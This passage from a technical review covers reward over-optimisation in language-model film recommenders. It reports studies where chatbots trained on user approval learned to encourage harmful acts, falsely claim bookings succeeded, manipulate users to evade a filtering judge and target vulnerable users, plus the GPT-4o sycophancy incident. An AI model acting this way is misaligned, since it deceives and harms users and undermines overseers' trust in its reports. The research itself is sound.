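Coste and colleagues tested all three rules on chatbot answers. To imitate disagreement between people, they gave 25% of the training pairs the wrong label. Each group, or ensemble, had five reward models trained on the same data with different random seeds. In best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 answers, both cautious rules prevented over-optimisation, but averaging did not. The ensembles improved final quality by up to about 75% over a single reward model.

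Reinforcement learning was harder to control. The cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but eliminated it only when combined with a KL penalty of weight 0.01. With a single reward model, eliminating it required a weight 20 times as large, which considerably lowered the final quality.

*RRM* (2024) points out that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it. One reason is that the members can share errors. In the example at the start of this section, choosing the best of 100 films with one predictor gave a true rating of 4.2. Averaging five predictors would raise that to 4.4 if their errors were independent, but only to 4.3 if they shared half of their error variance. Predictors trained on the same log all lack ratings from people who avoided a film, so they probably share many errors.

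The cautious rules also change what the target means. If the errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.4, the lowest of five predicted ratings is typically almost half a star below their average. A target of 4.0 is then much harder to reach, so the service has to reset the target using human ratings.

### Early stopping and KL penalties

Early stopping means ending training, or going back to an earlier version of the model, before quality falls too far. The predicted rating can't show when to stop, because it often keeps rising after true quality has peaked. Waiting for it to level off is no safer, since Wahi notes that quality may start to fall before then. The service needs evidence from outside the reward, such as fresh human ratings. Proxy points, described earlier, use the same kind of evidence to set a target in advance.

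Selection error affects this choice as well. Suppose the service saves ten equally good versions of the model and measures the average rating of each with a standard error of 0.05 stars. The version that looks best will appear about 0.08 stars better than it is. The service needs new ratings to check the result, as it does when choosing a target.

In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty acted much like early stopping. It limited how far the model moved but did not improve true quality at a given divergence, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings. Tan and colleagues tried penalty weights from 0.0001 to 0.1 in their recommender. Smaller weights generally worked better, but very low ones could make training too aggressive.

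A limit on the divergence does limit the damage. Wahi shows that

growth in the average overestimate ≤ M × √(KL divergence / 2)

where M is the difference between the predictor's largest and smallest errors. In the earlier example with four films, the predictor overrated film D by 1.8 stars and was right about the others, so M is 1.8. Reaching an average predicted rating of 4.0 took a divergence of 0.29, which means that the overestimate could grow by up to 0.69 stars. It actually grew by 0.44.

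### What to log during training

The film service can save the following measurements at regular intervals and compare them with the starting model's.

| Measurement | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Ratings from a second predictor, trained on different data and not used in the reward | They level off or fall while the predicted rating rises |
| Hit rate on held-out films that subscribers rated 4 or above | It falls |
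| Disagreement between predictors about the recommended films | It grows |
| Share of recommendations that have few ratings | It grows |
| KL divergence from the starting model | It grows without any gain in hit rate |
| Relevance of the recommendations and validity of their identifiers | Validity improves while relevance falls |
| Rank of the preferred film among all films, when training on pairs | It gets worse while the loss falls |
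| Share of groups in which every film earns the same reward | It is high, so the model learns little |
| Number of different films recommended | It shrinks |

Wahi describes test cases called canaries, whose official answers are deliberately wrong. A system that gives one of these answers may have gained access to the answer key. A film service could run a similar test with 50 films that the predictor rates higher than real users do, keeping those users' ratings out of the predictor's training data. If the model recommends these films more and more often, it is probably exploiting the predictor's errors.

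Some warning signs have harmless causes. The hit rate can fall because the tuned model finds good films that the old recommender never showed anyone. More recommendations of films with few ratings may mean that the model has become better at finding neglected films. But the second predictor can miss a problem if it shares the first one's errors. P4LM's model scores differed from its human ratings, which is a reason not to rely on models alone.

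When the measurements conflict, the service can pause training and ask people to rate 400 recommendations from the current version and 400 from the starting model. If ratings have a standard deviation of one star, the difference between the two averages has a margin of error of about 0.14 stars, which is small enough to detect a serious decline but not a small one. The service should decide before training how large a fall in the average human rating would make it go back to an earlier version, because a rising predicted rating will make it tempting to continue.

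## When recommendations narrow to fewer items

A film service can narrow its recommendations in two ways. It might show every subscriber the same 50 well-liked films, from comedies to westerns, and never recommend the other 4,950. Or it might still recommend all 5,000 films but give Joe only shipwreck romances and Ann only heist films. Each problem needs its own measures, because each person's list is still varied in the first case and the whole catalogue is still recommended in the second.

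### Measuring exposure and variety

Exposure is how often the service shows a film, counted over all subscribers. The simplest measure of it is the number of distinct first-ranked items. The service takes the film at the top of each subscriber's list and counts how many different films there are. Catalogue coverage is the share of the catalogue that appears in at least one list. A single appearance is enough, so coverage can stay high while a handful of films get almost all the exposure. The Gini coefficient measures this unevenness:

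G = Σ |exposure of film i − exposure of film j| / (2 × n² × average exposure)

The sum runs over every i and j among the n films. If five films share ten appearances equally, G is 0. If they get 6, 2, 1, 1 and 0 appearances, G is 0.52, although coverage is 80%. Most items in a large catalogue hardly ever appear, so values of G above 0.9 are common even before tuning. The counts also depend on the number of people tested, since 200 subscribers can't have more than 200 different films at the top of their lists. The service should therefore compare the starting and tuned models on the same subscribers.

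Researchers often measure variety within one list by intra-list distance, which is based on how much each pair of items differs, for example in genre. Another measure is category entropy, −Σ p × ln p, where p is each genre's share of the list. It is 0 for ten films of one genre, 0.69 for five films from each of two genres, and 2.30 for ten films from ten genres.

These measures can disagree. On Spotify data, *DPE-Rec* (2026), a system that builds bundles of items, spread its recommendations over more kinds of content than a rival did but covered less of the catalogue. Invented items can also make a recommender look more varied than it is. In *EchoTrace* (2026), a language model that recommended items directly showed no more popularity bias than users' own choices, but between 4% and 13% of the items it recommended did not exist. The service should remove such items before calculating any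 of these measures.

### A diverse scorer and a narrow recommender

Li and colleagues provide the most direct evidence of narrowing across users. They trained a small language model using rewards from a collaborative filter, SASRec, the conventional recommender from the previous section. The rewards were based on SASRec's next-item scores rather than predicted star ratings. Their Amazon data covered 7,819 beauty products with 15,750 test users, and 10,052 sports products with 19,679 test users. Every run started from the same supervised model and continued for 400 GRPO steps, with 16 proposals per user history. The table gives the results for semantic identifiers, averaged over three runs.

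| Reward | Beauty: distinct first-ranked items | Beauty: hit rate at 10 | Sports: distinct first-ranked items | Sports: hit rate at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 1,317 | 8.51% | 840 | 4.73% |
| SASRec's score | 837 | 8.43% | 169 | 4.18% |
| Random numbers | 1,313 | 8.49% | 840 | 4.76% |
| Exact match plus a rank-aware penalty | 1,659 | 8.76% | 788 | 4.95% |

Training on SASRec's scores reduced the number of distinct first-ranked items by 36% on Beauty and by 80% on Sports. The researchers call a fall of at least 30% an exposure collapse. Training on random rewards changed almost nothing, so reinforcement learning alone does not cause the collapse. The number of distinct first-ranked items still fell when each product had its own token instead of a series of codes, from 857 to 544 on Beauty and from 463 to 168 on Sports.

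The hit rate on Beauty barely changed, so a developer who monitored only accuracy would have missed the collapse. The average also hid worse recommendations for users whose next product was neither very popular nor very obscure. Their hit rate fell from 3.46% to 3.15% on Beauty and from 1.23% to 0.54% on Sports.

SASRec's own recommendations were diverse. When it ranked the catalogue directly, it put 3,407 different products first on Beauty and 1,356 on Sports, more than the language model did before or after tuning. To find out what went wrong between the scorer and the tuned model, Li and colleagues split each score into two parts:

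score = the item's average over all users + this user's deviation from that average

Suppose film A has an average predicted rating of 4.5 stars and film B has 3.8. Joe's deviations from these averages are −0.2 and +0.4, so his predicted ratings are 4.3 and 4.2, and the reward favours film A. If the service subtracts the averages, the rewards become −0.2 and +0.4, so film B has the higher reward.

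A film's average predicted rating probably matters more in training than in direct ranking because the language model uses the same parameters for every user. Film A earns a high reward in nearly every group of proposals that contains it, whoever the user is, so training keeps raising its probability. Users' deviations from that average raise a film's probability for some users and lower it for others, and the model has to learn from users' histories when to do each.

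The researchers estimated each item's average from 4,000 user histories and then trained the model on different versions of the score.

| Reward | Beauty: distinct first-ranked items | Beauty: hit rate at 10 | Sports: distinct first-ranked items | Sports: hit rate at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The item's average only | 32 | 3.18% | 15 | 3.06% |
| Score minus the item's average (centring) | 1,830 | 8.13% | 699 | 4.33% |
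| Centred score divided by the item's standard deviation (standardisation) | 1,915 | 8.18% | 1,652 | 4.64% |
| SASRec's score minus a popularity penalty | 1,377 | 8.52% | 349 | 4.47% |
| SASRec's score with ten times the KL penalty | 847 | 8.43% | 192 | 4.26% |

When only the average was rewarded, just 32 different products appeared at the top of 15,750 lists. Removing the average from the reward restored most or all of the lost variety. This is good evidence that rewarding the average contributes to the collapse, although the experiments don't show how much of the original collapse it caused.

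Standardisation also corrects for items whose scores vary widely between users. If film B's predicted ratings have a standard deviation of 0.8, Joe's deviation of +0.4 becomes 0.5. On a film most people agree about, with a standard deviation of 0.2, a deviation of +0.3 becomes 1.5. The researchers set a minimum for the divisor so that tiny standard deviations don't produce very large rewards.

The stronger KL penalty made almost no difference. Its weight was still only 0.01, while GRPO rescales the rewards in each group to a standard deviation of 1, so the penalty may have been too weak. A much heavier penalty might preserve variety, but it would also limit useful changes.

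### What centring costs

On Beauty with semantic identifiers, centring lowered the hit rate by 0.3 percentage points compared with SASRec's uncorrected score, a statistically significant difference in all three runs. The hit rate was slightly higher with centring in the other three settings. With a different scorer on Sports, standardisation raised the number of different items ranked first from 412 to 3,079 but lowered the hit rate from 4.75% to 3.92%.

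Removing only half of each item's average may work better than removing all of it. When Li and colleagues did this, the model put 1,349 different products first on Beauty, slightly more than the starting model, with almost the same hit rate (8.50%). On Sports the hit rate was 4.56%, higher than with full centring or none, but the number of first-ranked products recovered only to 364. The exact-match reward had a higher hit rate than any of these versions with semantic identifiers and kept most or all of the variety. However, the exact-match run used a higher learning rate, so the comparison is not entirely fair.

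Centring creates another problem for a service with a rating target. Suppose film C has an average predicted rating of 2.0, and Joe's deviation is +1.0. Centring ranks it above films A and B, although Joe's predicted rating for it is 3.0. The service could avoid this by requiring a predicted rating of at least 4.0 and using the centred score only to choose among the films that qualify. Joe would then get film B instead of film A, although his predicted rating for B is 0.1 stars lower.

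Centring only makes sense if the deviations reflect Joe's taste. The predictor that Mamie and van den Bergh tested had learned little about individual taste, so centring it would remove most of what it had learned and could leave mainly noise. The recommendations would then be more varied but no more tailored to Joe.

### Popularity penalties

A service can also lower the reward for recommending popular items. Petrov and Macdonald (2024), in *Aligning GPTRec with Beyond-Accuracy Goals with Reinforcement Learning*, did this with GPTRec, a recommender that has a language model's architecture but learns only from sequences of items. It picks the ten items in a list one at a time, so it can take its earlier picks into account. The reward for each item is an accuracy score minus a weight times the item's popularity. In the table, a popularity of 1 means recommending the most popular items to everybody.

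| Weight of the penalty | MovieLens: hit rate at 10 | MovieLens: popularity | Steam: hit rate at 10 | Steam: popularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.9% | 0.42 | 17.1% | 0.50 |
| 3 | 27.3% | 0.39 | 16.1% | 0.34 |
| 6 | 21.5% | 0.17 | 9.6% | 0.10 |

A moderate penalty lowered accuracy only slightly, and on Steam it cut the popularity of the recommended items by a third. Doubling the penalty lowered accuracy far more. The penalty's weight has no natural meaning, so a service has to try several values.

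Petrov and Macdonald also trained versions with a bonus for variety within each list. On MovieLens, a bonus weight of 1 raised the intra-list distance from 0.29 to 0.43, but it also raised the average popularity of the recommended films from 0.42 to 0.50 and lowered the hit rate to 17.5%. The model had apparently learned to recommend famous films from many genres. Making each list more varied can therefore worsen the narrowing across users.

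On Beauty, the popularity penalty that Li and colleagues tried reduced accuracy less than centring did, but it also restored less variety. The two corrections partly overlap. An item's purchase count accounted for 38% of the variation in its average score on Beauty and 67% on Sports.

### Preference pairs that favour popular items

Much of the narrowing starts before anyone adds a learned reward. *Large Language Models as Recommender Systems* (2024) found that untuned language models usually favoured popular films less than collaborative filters did. Supervised fine-tuning then teaches a model to copy logs in which popular items appear most often. *RosePO* (Liao, He and colleagues, 2024) identified this as a source of popularity bias and proposed using popular items as the rejected examples in later preference training.

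Direct preference optimisation (DPO) with randomly chosen rejected items can make the bias much stronger. The paper on *SPRec* shows that the best solution to the DPO objective is then

tuned probability ∝ starting probability × (how often the item is preferred / how often it is rejected)^(1/β)

Suppose the starting model is equally likely to recommend two films, and both are rejected equally often, but one is preferred in twice as many pairs. The tuned model recommends that film twice as often as the other with β = 1, 4 times as often with β = 0.5, and 1,024 times as often with β = 0.1. In an experiment with 100 items and no user histories, a model given supervised training slightly favoured the 20 most popular items, and one tuned with DPO recommended almost nothing else.

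SPRec uses a form of self-play to reduce this narrowing. In each round, the model trains on the items users chose and then on pairs in which its own latest recommendations are the rejected items. If it recommends *Titanic* to everyone, *Titanic* is the rejected film in many pairs, so its probability falls. The next table compares SPRec with supervised training and with a version of DPO that uses several random rejected items. Each model made one recommendation for each of about 1,000 test cases, but the hit rate is based on its top five.

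| Dataset and training | Different items per 100 recommendations | Share of the three most recommended items | Hit rate at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, supervised only | 19 | 26% | 3.5% |
| MovieLens, DPO with random items | 18 | 24% | 3.1% |
| MovieLens, SPRec | 28 | 15% | 3.9% |
| Goodreads, supervised only | 14 | 32% | 3.1% |
| Goodreads, DPO with random items | 16 | 33% | 4.2% |
| Goodreads, SPRec | 21 | 22% | 3.3% |

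Self-play increased variety on both datasets. On Goodreads, a site for book readers, it was less accurate than DPO with random items, but the difference is only nine hits in 1,000 and could be due to chance. Removing the supervised step from each round reduced the hit rate on MovieLens to 1.8%, because the model learned what to avoid without enough training on what people choose.

A service that takes its pairs from a rating predictor can use the same idea, but the model's own recommendations are often good. If Joe would love *Titanic*, it is a mistake to treat it as a rejected film. The service could reject only the frequent recommendations whose predicted rating for that subscriber is below 4.0.

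### Rare items and shared codes

The codes that identify items also add bias. In *Echoes in Filter Bubble*, Yin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that the most popular 20% of items made up more than 97% of the recommendations from three recommenders that generate semantic identifiers. Some imbalance is reasonable because people choose popular items more often, but these models almost never recommended the other 80% of items.

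At every position, supervised training raises the probability of the correct code and lowers the others. Codes that belong mainly to rare items are seldom correct, so training mostly lowers their probability. This bias multiplies across the positions in an item's identifier. Suppose a rare film shares its early codes with popular films and competes with them at three positions, and the model underestimates the probability of the rare film's code by a factor of 1.5 at each one. The film's overall probability is then too low by a factor of 1.5³, or about 3.4.

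Yin and colleagues reduced the number of positions at which rare items compete with popular ones. Their system, Ghost, assigns codes to the popular items first. Each rare item then reuses all the codes of the most similar popular item and adds a few of its own, so the model has to choose between the two at only one position. The researchers also penalised the model for giving similar popular items a high probability when the user chose a rare one.

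On musical instruments, rare items made up 38% of Ghost's recommendations, compared with 2% of one rival's. Ghost raised the hit rate at 10 for rare items from 0.40% to 1.73%, but lowered the overall hit rate from 10.46% to 10.17%. Across three datasets, its overall hit rate was on average 7.5% lower, in relative terms, than the strongest rival's. Most of the gain for rare items came from the new codes. With the penalty alone, the hit rate for rare items on musical instruments was only 0.95%.

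These experiments used supervised training. Adding a rating-based reward would leave this bias in place, because a model gets no reward for films it never proposes. A service whose starting model already recommends little of the catalogue should fix that before tuning for predicted ratings.

### Popular films may simply be better

One objection to all these remedies is that popular films may be popular because they are good. If so, penalizing popularity improves coverage but makes the recommendations worse. *Neutralizing Popularity Bias in LLM-based Recommendation via Counterfactual Reasoning Guidelines* (2025) tries to remove only the influence of popularity that a user's own history does not support. For example, if a user has enjoyed three shipwreck romances, *Titanic* is a sensible recommendation however many other people have seen it.

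Evidence from Netflix suggests that popularity is a useful but insufficient guide to quality. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) estimates that replacing the current recommender would reduce engagement by 16% with random recommendations, 12% with the most popular titles and 4% with traditional matrix factorisation. Recommending popular titles or using matrix factorisation would also make viewing much less diverse. These estimates come from a model of viewers' behaviour, which the researchers checked with a randomised experiment, and they concern engagement, not ratings.

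Hit rates can't answer the question, because they count a good film as a miss if the old recommender never showed it to anyone. The film service could take popular and little-shown films with the same predicted ratings, recommend them to randomly chosen subscribers, and compare the ratings they receive. If the little-shown films are rated just as highly, the service can recommend them more often without lowering satisfaction. If they are rated clearly lower, the predictor overrates them, and pushing the model towards them would lower satisfaction.

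### Does each person's list get narrower?

Live experiments have had mixed results. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes a test on about 900,000 Spotify subscribers in 17 countries. Personalised recommendations led people to listen to more podcasts but to a narrower range of them. Listening across all users still became more diverse, because people narrowed their listening in different ways. The survey also covers a retail study that found the opposite pattern, with collaborative filtering making each customer's purchases more varied but total sales more concentrated.

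*Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (2025) found no such trade-off in a test on a news site. Readers with personalised recommendations explored a broader range of articles each day than the control group and clicked on less popular ones. The comparison was with a site that had shown everybody much the same stories, which probably made improvement easier.

People don't necessarily want more variety. In a 53-day live deployment, *Beyond Centralization* (2026) recorded a click-through rate of 65.4% for standard recommendations, 3.3 percentage points higher than for a version with added diversity. Participants did use the controls, changing their settings 248 times, and the paper recommends offering diversity as an option. A film service could let viewers ask for something different one evening without imposing variety on them every evening. Clicks are a poor measure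 of whether people value variety, though, since an unfamiliar film may attract fewer clicks but get higher ratings from those who watch it.

None of these live results shows what happens when a service tunes a language model on predicted ratings.

### Retraining on the model's own recommendations

A service that regularly retrains its recommender creates a feedback loop. Subscribers choose from the films it recommends, and those choices become the training data for the next version. The detailed evidence on the effects of this loop comes from simulations.

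Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, began with real records from 1,021 Amazon shoppers and 366 users of the music service Last.fm. They simulated two years of further choices with eight conventional recommenders, retraining each one every month. The simulated users followed recommendations between 0% and 100% of the time, depending on the run.

At the end of the two years, users who relied more on recommendations generally spread their choices more evenly over the items they consumed. An earlier paper, *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025), also reported that individuals bought a broader range of items while overall demand became more concentrated. But when Barlacchi and colleagues followed each group over time, individual variety fell steadily in all of them. It fell even among users who ignored recommendations,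 so the recommender can't be the only cause. The simulated users chose mostly from popular items and items they had bought before, which would narrow their habits even without recommendations.

Recommendations had a clearer effect on total demand. With one recommender on the Amazon data, the Gini coefficient of purchases rose from 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations to 0.95 when everyone did. The differences on Last.fm were small.

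Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, tested recommenders that generate item codes. Language-model agents simulated 4,905 buyers of office products and 19,412 buyers of toys. In each of 15 rounds, an agent saw five products and picked one, and the researchers then retrained the recommender on the choices.

The variety of categories in each agent's list fell in most cases, but more slowly with the code-generating models than with conventional ones. Agents' lists also stayed more distinct from one another with the code-generating models. For office products, the average overlap between two agents' lists (shared products divided by all distinct products in either list) reached 22% with SASRec but only 6% with a language-model recommender. Exposure still generally became more concentrated on a few products with all the recommenders.

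Yang and colleagues also measured how varied the codes were. In TIGER, an earlier code-generating recommender, the entropy of the first code fell by 54% over the 15 rounds, while that of the third code fell by only 13%. The share of recommendations using the ten most common first codes rose from 27% to 87%. On the film service, this would be like recommending a few broad kinds of film to nearly everyone while still varying the titles within them. A count of distinct films might not show this narrowing, so the service should also track how many first codes its model uses.

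Model size also made a difference. On toys, a model with 3 billion parameters still used 233 of the 256 possible third codes after the last round, while a model with 0.5 billion used 70.

The language models in this simulation had only supervised training, without a reward from predicted ratings. The researchers ran each configuration once and did not compare the agents' choices with those of real customers. Every agent also had to pick one of the five products it saw, whereas a real customer can leave without choosing any.

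## When the model changes how people rate

A perfect rating predictor would prevent many of the failures described so far, but training on its predictions could still go wrong. Suppose Joe would give *Titanic* 4.0 stars after reading a plain description and watching the film, but 4.4 stars if the description had also complimented his taste in epics. A perfect predictor that takes descriptions into account would predict both ratings correctly. Training would then favour flattery, and a calibration table would show no error because the predictions match Joe's ratings.

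The service could also raise Joe's ratings by changing his taste. If action films are plentiful and their fans rate generously, turning Joe into an action fan brings the average predicted rating closer to the target. A more accurate predictor doesn't remove this incentive.

### How easily ratings move

Showing people a predicted rating can bias their own. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Effects of Personalized Recommendations Versus Aggregate Ratings on Post-Consumption Preference Responses*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues compared personal predictions with average ratings from other customers. Each biased the ratings that people gave after trying the product, by similar amounts. Showing both together did not increase the bias, and the personal prediction tended to have more influence than the average. If a displayed prediction pulls Joe's rating towards it, the predictor will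 look more accurate than it is.

This effect may grow as a recommender improves. *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (2025) describes a music experiment in which cues about whether a listener would like a song changed the listener's rating, particularly when the listener trusted the system. Listeners trusted accurate systems more, and trust formed within about ten songs.

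A description of a product's quality can also keep affecting ratings after people have used the product. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people work with chat assistants after reading a page that overstated, understated or correctly stated the assistant's abilities. Before using the assistant, people who had read the overstated version rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 for the understated version. The gap narrowed after three tasks but didn't close. The quality of the work depended on the assistant's true ability, not the description. Films differ from chat assistants, but a service that rewrites its film descriptions should expect ratings to change somewhat even if the films stay the same.

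### Training on simulated approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what happens when training rewards a chatbot for approval it can influence. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model with safety training. Other language models simulated the users and gave its responses a thumbs up or down. After each round, a method called Kahneman–Tversky optimisation made approved responses more probable and disapproved ones less probable. Unlike direct preference optimisation, which needs pairs of responses to compare, this method needs only a good or bad label for each response. The updated model then held new conversations.

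| Setting | What earned approval | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Supporting a harmful wish | To encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Travel booking with a faulty tool | Not mentioning the error | To claim success or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice about trying something harmful | The user trying it and enjoying it | To leave out the risks |
| Political questions | Agreement | To agree with even the most extreme views |

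These behaviours appeared within a few rounds, although the original model had rarely shown most of them. The researchers saw similar increases with Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

At first, every simulated user rewarded harmful responses. For the therapy setting, the researchers then assumed that most users would reward sensible advice, while a minority would reward encouragement. They gave the minority backgrounds that suggested they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were in this minority, the model learned to recognise them and encouraged their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else suitable advice. This also happened when the backgrounds did not describe the users as gullible.

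The average rating would hardly reveal such targeting. If flattery raised the ratings of 2% of the film service's subscribers by one star and left the others unchanged, the average would rise by 0.02 stars. With a standard deviation of one star, the service would need about 39,000 ratings of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If it did detect the rise, it would probably mistake it for an improvement.

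Williams and colleagues tried two main remedies. They first mixed examples from safety datasets into the training data, up to 75% of the total. This barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, but it did improve the model's scores on standard tests for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users. Those tests were poor at detecting the problem, since a model trained without any remedy, with 2% of users open to manipulation, scored about the same as the original model.

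The other remedy used GPT-4o-mini as a judge to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The researchers tried several versions, including a detailed set of principles and a five-point scale of harm. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead, for example by questioning a trip to New York because of the weather. This manipulation was harder for the judge to detect.

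The main limitation of these experiments is that the users were language models following the researchers' prompts. The results show what training does with such feedback, but not how many people would give it. The researchers describe the harmful-advice setting as unrealistic. Conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, because training on longer ones was unstable, and another language model judged much of the behaviour. The 2% result makes realism less important, because only a few users have to respond this way. But the model must also be able to identify them, which may be easier for a recommender with years of viewing history.

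### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April, changed the model's instructions two days later to limit the damage, and began restoring the earlier version on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down, and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

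A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the main reward is 1.0 for an honest answer and 0.7 for a flattering one, while the predicted chance of a thumbs up is 0.5 for the honest answer and 0.9 for the flattering one. If that chance counts half as much as the main reward, the honest answer scores higher, 1.25 to 1.15. If the two count equally, the flattering answer scores higher, 1.6 to 1.5, even though the main reward is the same. OpenAI has not said what weights it used.

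OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of its release tests specifically measured sycophancy. In the A/B test, which compares two versions on randomly chosen users, the small group who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results from users. The A/B test relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it partly measured the same approval that training had increased.

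OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also said that problems with a model's personality, reliability or honesty could now block a release even if the A/B results looked good, and it planned to let volunteers test models early. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

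The film service could make a similar mistake by adding a predicted rating to a reward that already includes a check for factual accuracy, although a model that outputs only film identifiers can't flatter people as a chat assistant like ChatGPT can. The service should check that accuracy still has enough influence after the change. If it tests the new model only by asking for ratings, it will have no independent evidence that subscribers are better off.

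### Estimating shifts in taste

Shifts in taste can build up over many recommendations, so a service may not notice them until after release. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose estimating them in advance. They represent a user's current taste and each item as lists of numbers, much like the latent factors described earlier. Their procedure is:

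1. Collect histories of what users saw and chose.
2. Train a network to estimate the taste that best explains each user's next choice.
3. Let a proposed recommender show items to a simulated user, and use the network to simulate the choice and the user's taste afterwards.
4. Repeat this many times and see where tastes end up.

To decide which shifts deserve attention, the researchers compare them with "safe" tastes. One option is the user's original taste. Another is the taste the user would develop with random recommendations, which they call a natural preference shift and use as a rough stand-in for having no recommender. The distance from a safe taste is

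Σ (value of each chosen item under the new taste − its value under the safe taste)

In the two-factor example from the background section, spectacle added 0.4 stars to Joe's predicted rating for *Titanic*. If months of action films doubled his interest in spectacle, spectacle would add 0.8 stars, so the distance from his original taste would be 0.4 stars for this film.

The researchers then penalise such shifts by training the recommender to maximise

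value under the current taste + ν₁ × value under the original taste + ν₂ × value under the natural taste

where ν₁ and ν₂ set the weight of each safe taste. They tested equal weights on simulated users. Some recommenders considered only the next choice, while others planned for engagement over ten steps. The scores below measure simulated engagement, not star ratings.

| Recommender | Value under current taste | Under original taste | Under natural taste | Total |
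|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next choice only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Next choice only, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-term recommender produced the most engagement, but its items would have had no net value when judged by the users' original tastes. The penalty largely prevented this but reduced engagement by about 30%. As expected, the penalised version has the highest total, because it was trained to maximise that total.

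These results used the simulated users' true tastes. With tastes estimated from behaviour, the method still ranked the recommenders correctly but could greatly overestimate their totals, giving one unpenalised recommender 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36.

The researchers had also designed the simulation so that users with certain tastes were more predictable, which meant the recommender could do better by moving people towards those tastes. This may not work with real users. The method also requires an assumption about how taste leads to choices, and random recommendations are an odd way to model how tastes develop naturally. If the service picked films at random from all 5,000, Joe might give up on films altogether.

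Most of the training methods in earlier sections reward one recommendation at a time, so they give the model no credit for changing Joe's taste now to get higher ratings later. That reduces the risk, but in the simulation, even the recommender that considered only the next choice moved users away from their original tastes. A model that optimizes for the sum of Joe's next 20 ratings has a stronger incentive to change his taste.

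### Which preferences should count

The penalty gives weight to Joe's original taste, but whether it deserves any is debatable. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a man called Bob who doesn't want a recommender to show him conspiracy theories. The first one would be worth −100 to him, but it would also make him a believer, so each later one would be worth +100. The total after three recommendations is +100, so a system that maximises the sum of his reactions at each moment would convert him. If his original preferences decide, the system should never show him any conspiracy theories.

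Following a person's original preferences can also lead to bad results. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to become a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. He becomes one and hates it. A system that follows his original wish would push him to become a poet and to remain one.

The researchers compare eight answers to the question of whose judgement should count.

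| Preferences that count | Main objection |
|---|---|
| Those at each moment | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Final ones | Rewards any influence that people end up endorsing |
| Original ones | Can stop people from changing their minds |
| Those people would have developed without the system | Gives up on helping people develop better ones |
| Those at each moment, with no influence allowed | May leave the system almost nothing to do |
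| Those at each moment, looking only one step ahead | Can still reward clickbait |
| One set that someone considers correct | Someone has to choose it |
| All those a person could come to have, each of which must prefer the result to inaction | May allow only inaction |

Planning further ahead helps with clickbait because the system accounts for the later loss of trust. But it also gives the system time to benefit from converting Bob, so no planning horizon avoids every kind of harmful influence.

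Ratings alone can't settle the question either. Suppose Joe would have given a set of films 2.5 stars, but after a year of recommendations he gives them 4.5. Most people would say the service had broadened his taste if the films were Korean dramas he had avoided because of the subtitles, but that it had misled him if they were conspiracy documentaries, even though the ratings are the same in both cases.

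Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that influence on preferences is unavoidable and not bad in itself. They criticise the last rule in the table because inaction always satisfies it, so following it would often mean doing nothing. They would instead allow influence within limits. One limit concerns conflict between short-term wants and longer-term values. Another, reflective endorsement, requires that people, judging by their final preferences, do not regret what happened.

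Reflective endorsement faces the same objection as final preferences, since someone who has come to believe in conspiracies may be glad that he did. Kanwal and Tran therefore also want to restrict how much a system can shift preferences and beliefs, but their proposal is a mathematical outline that hasn't been tested. In many cases, the film service could simply ask Joe in advance. If he says he would like to get into Korean cinema, helping him do so respects both his original wishes and his later taste.

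### When persuasion is legitimate

A good description can lead Joe to watch and enjoy a subtitled film he would otherwise have skipped. *The Effectiveness of Personalized Movie Explanations* (2008) distinguishes effectiveness from persuasion. An effective explanation helps people judge correctly how much they will like an item, while persuasion concerns only the rating they give before trying it. If two descriptions each lead Joe to expect a 4.5-star film, and after watching he gives the first film 4.4 and the second 3.2, the descriptions were equally persuasive but only the first was effective.

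Recent experiments show that recommending assistants can be very persuasive. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book with either a search engine or a chatbot. The chatbots used five leading models of the time, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers secretly picked a fifth of the books at random to promote. In the table, detection is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were in fact promoted. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

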